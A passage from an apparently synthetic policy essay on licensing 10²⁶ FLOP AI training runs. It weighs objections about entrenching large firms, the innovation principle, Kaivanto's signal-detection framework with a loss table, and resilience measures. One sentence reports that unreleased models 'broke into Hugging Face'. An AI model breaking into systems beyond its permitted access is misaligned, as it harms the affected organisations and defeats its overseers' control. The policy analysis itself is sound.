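There is still a case for a national law, because a company cannot move a large data centre quickly and other states could copy the law. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails for AI, including checks by independent experts, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Britain will be more persuasive in asking other states to accept such checks if it already applies them at home.

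#### Entrenching large firms

AEI also warns that precaution could "justify protectionist measures". A new developer may have only fifty employees, while a large one can employ that many just to write safety cases. If only large firms can get licences, the law protects them from competition.

The cost of applying is not yet a strong argument against a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost tens of millions of euros, which implies hundreds of millions for 10²⁶ FLOP at the same prices. A company with that much to spend can afford an application. The argument gets stronger as chips become cheaper and ordinary firms reach the threshold, so the authority needs the power to raise the threshold.

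Companies that trained powerful models before the law took effect would also have an advantage, because they would keep those models while newcomers had to qualify. The clauses should therefore also cover further training and internal use of existing models. However, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that measures that decentralise the industry may make enforcement harder. A regulator can inspect a few companies much more easily than hundreds.

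Discretion can also favour some firms over others. When the US government released models first to selected organisations, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The best answer to that complaint is to publish conditions that apply equally to every developer.

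#### The innovation principle

Some critics want a competing principle, under which EU institutions would have to consider how new rules affect innovation. The European Regulation and Innovation Forum, an industry group, has argued since 2013 that whenever the institutions consider new rules, "the impact on innovation should be fully assessed and addressed". Others go further and would permit new technology by default. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes the choice as one between the red light of precaution and the green light of permission.

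Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the two principles are compatible in their weak forms. The weak precautionary principle is a reminder to consider the harm from mistakenly allowing something dangerous, and the weak innovation principle is a reminder to consider the loss from mistakenly stopping something safe. The strong forms conflict because, under each, one mistake is considered so bad that no amount of the other could outweigh it.

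Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, which engineers developed to decide when a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. In simplified form, the regulator compares

r = (1 − p) · A / (p · B)

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, A is the loss from stopping a safe model, and B is the loss from allowing a dangerous one. If r is very small, the light should be red. If it is very large, the light should be green. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, which he calls the amber light. How wide the amber range is depends on how well the available science can tell dangerous models from safe ones.

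Suppose p is 1 in 100 and A is £2 billion. A good test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. A poor test flags 60 per cent and 40 per cent. The regulator can halt every model, allow every model, or halt only those that the test flags. These are the expected losses per model:

| Policy | If B is £1,000 billion | If B is £100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Halt every model | £1.98 billion | £1.98 billion |
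| Allow every model | £10 billion | £1 billion |
| Follow the good test | £1.2 billion | £0.3 billion |
| Follow the poor test | £4.8 billion | £1.2 billion |

A regulator with a good test does best to follow it in both columns. If the test is poor, the regulator does better to ignore it and either halt everything, if the stakes are high, or allow everything, if they are lower. If monitoring keeps getting worse, the middle course that most governments prefer becomes harder to defend, and the dispute becomes about how large B is.

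Kaivanto also points out that whether precaution is justified depends on the measure, because the consequences of error differ from one measure to another. Evidence that supports a 28-day stop may be far too weak to support a ban, so an argument for or against "precaution" is incomplete unless it names a measure.

Kaivanto's reconciliation is least convincing for the models that cause most concern. He recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product on a limited scale under supervision. The AI Act provides for them, but The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) describes their ability to deliver safety as an open and contested question. Kaivanto excludes general-purpose models because they have so many uses that nobody can list the possible losses. He also expects interest groups to fight over the values of A and B. A regulator could therefore use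 his method to decide which questions to ask about a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but not to get the numbers.

#### Resilience instead of restriction

Another objection is that governments should prioritise making society resilient to AI's effects instead of holding back the models. People who hold this view may still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how fast the effects arrive.

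Resilience means being able to withstand an attack or accident, whatever its cause. Hospitals can keep offline copies of their records, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and utilities can repair software flaws faster. None of these measures requires predicting which model will be dangerous. They also work against models trained abroad, which a German or British trigger may never reach.

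If harm comes mainly through widespread use, the argument weakens the case for stopping training, because there would be time to respond after release. It is weaker for harm that does not require widespread use. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not yet reached the public, so slow adoption by ordinary organisations offered no protection. A country also cannot easily become resilient to a new pathogen within weeks.

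A legislature could do both. It could require large developers to warn hospitals, utilities and software makers about a model's dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and use part of the levy on training runs to pay for these organizations' defenses. The defenses would still be useful if the authority licensed a model it should have refused.
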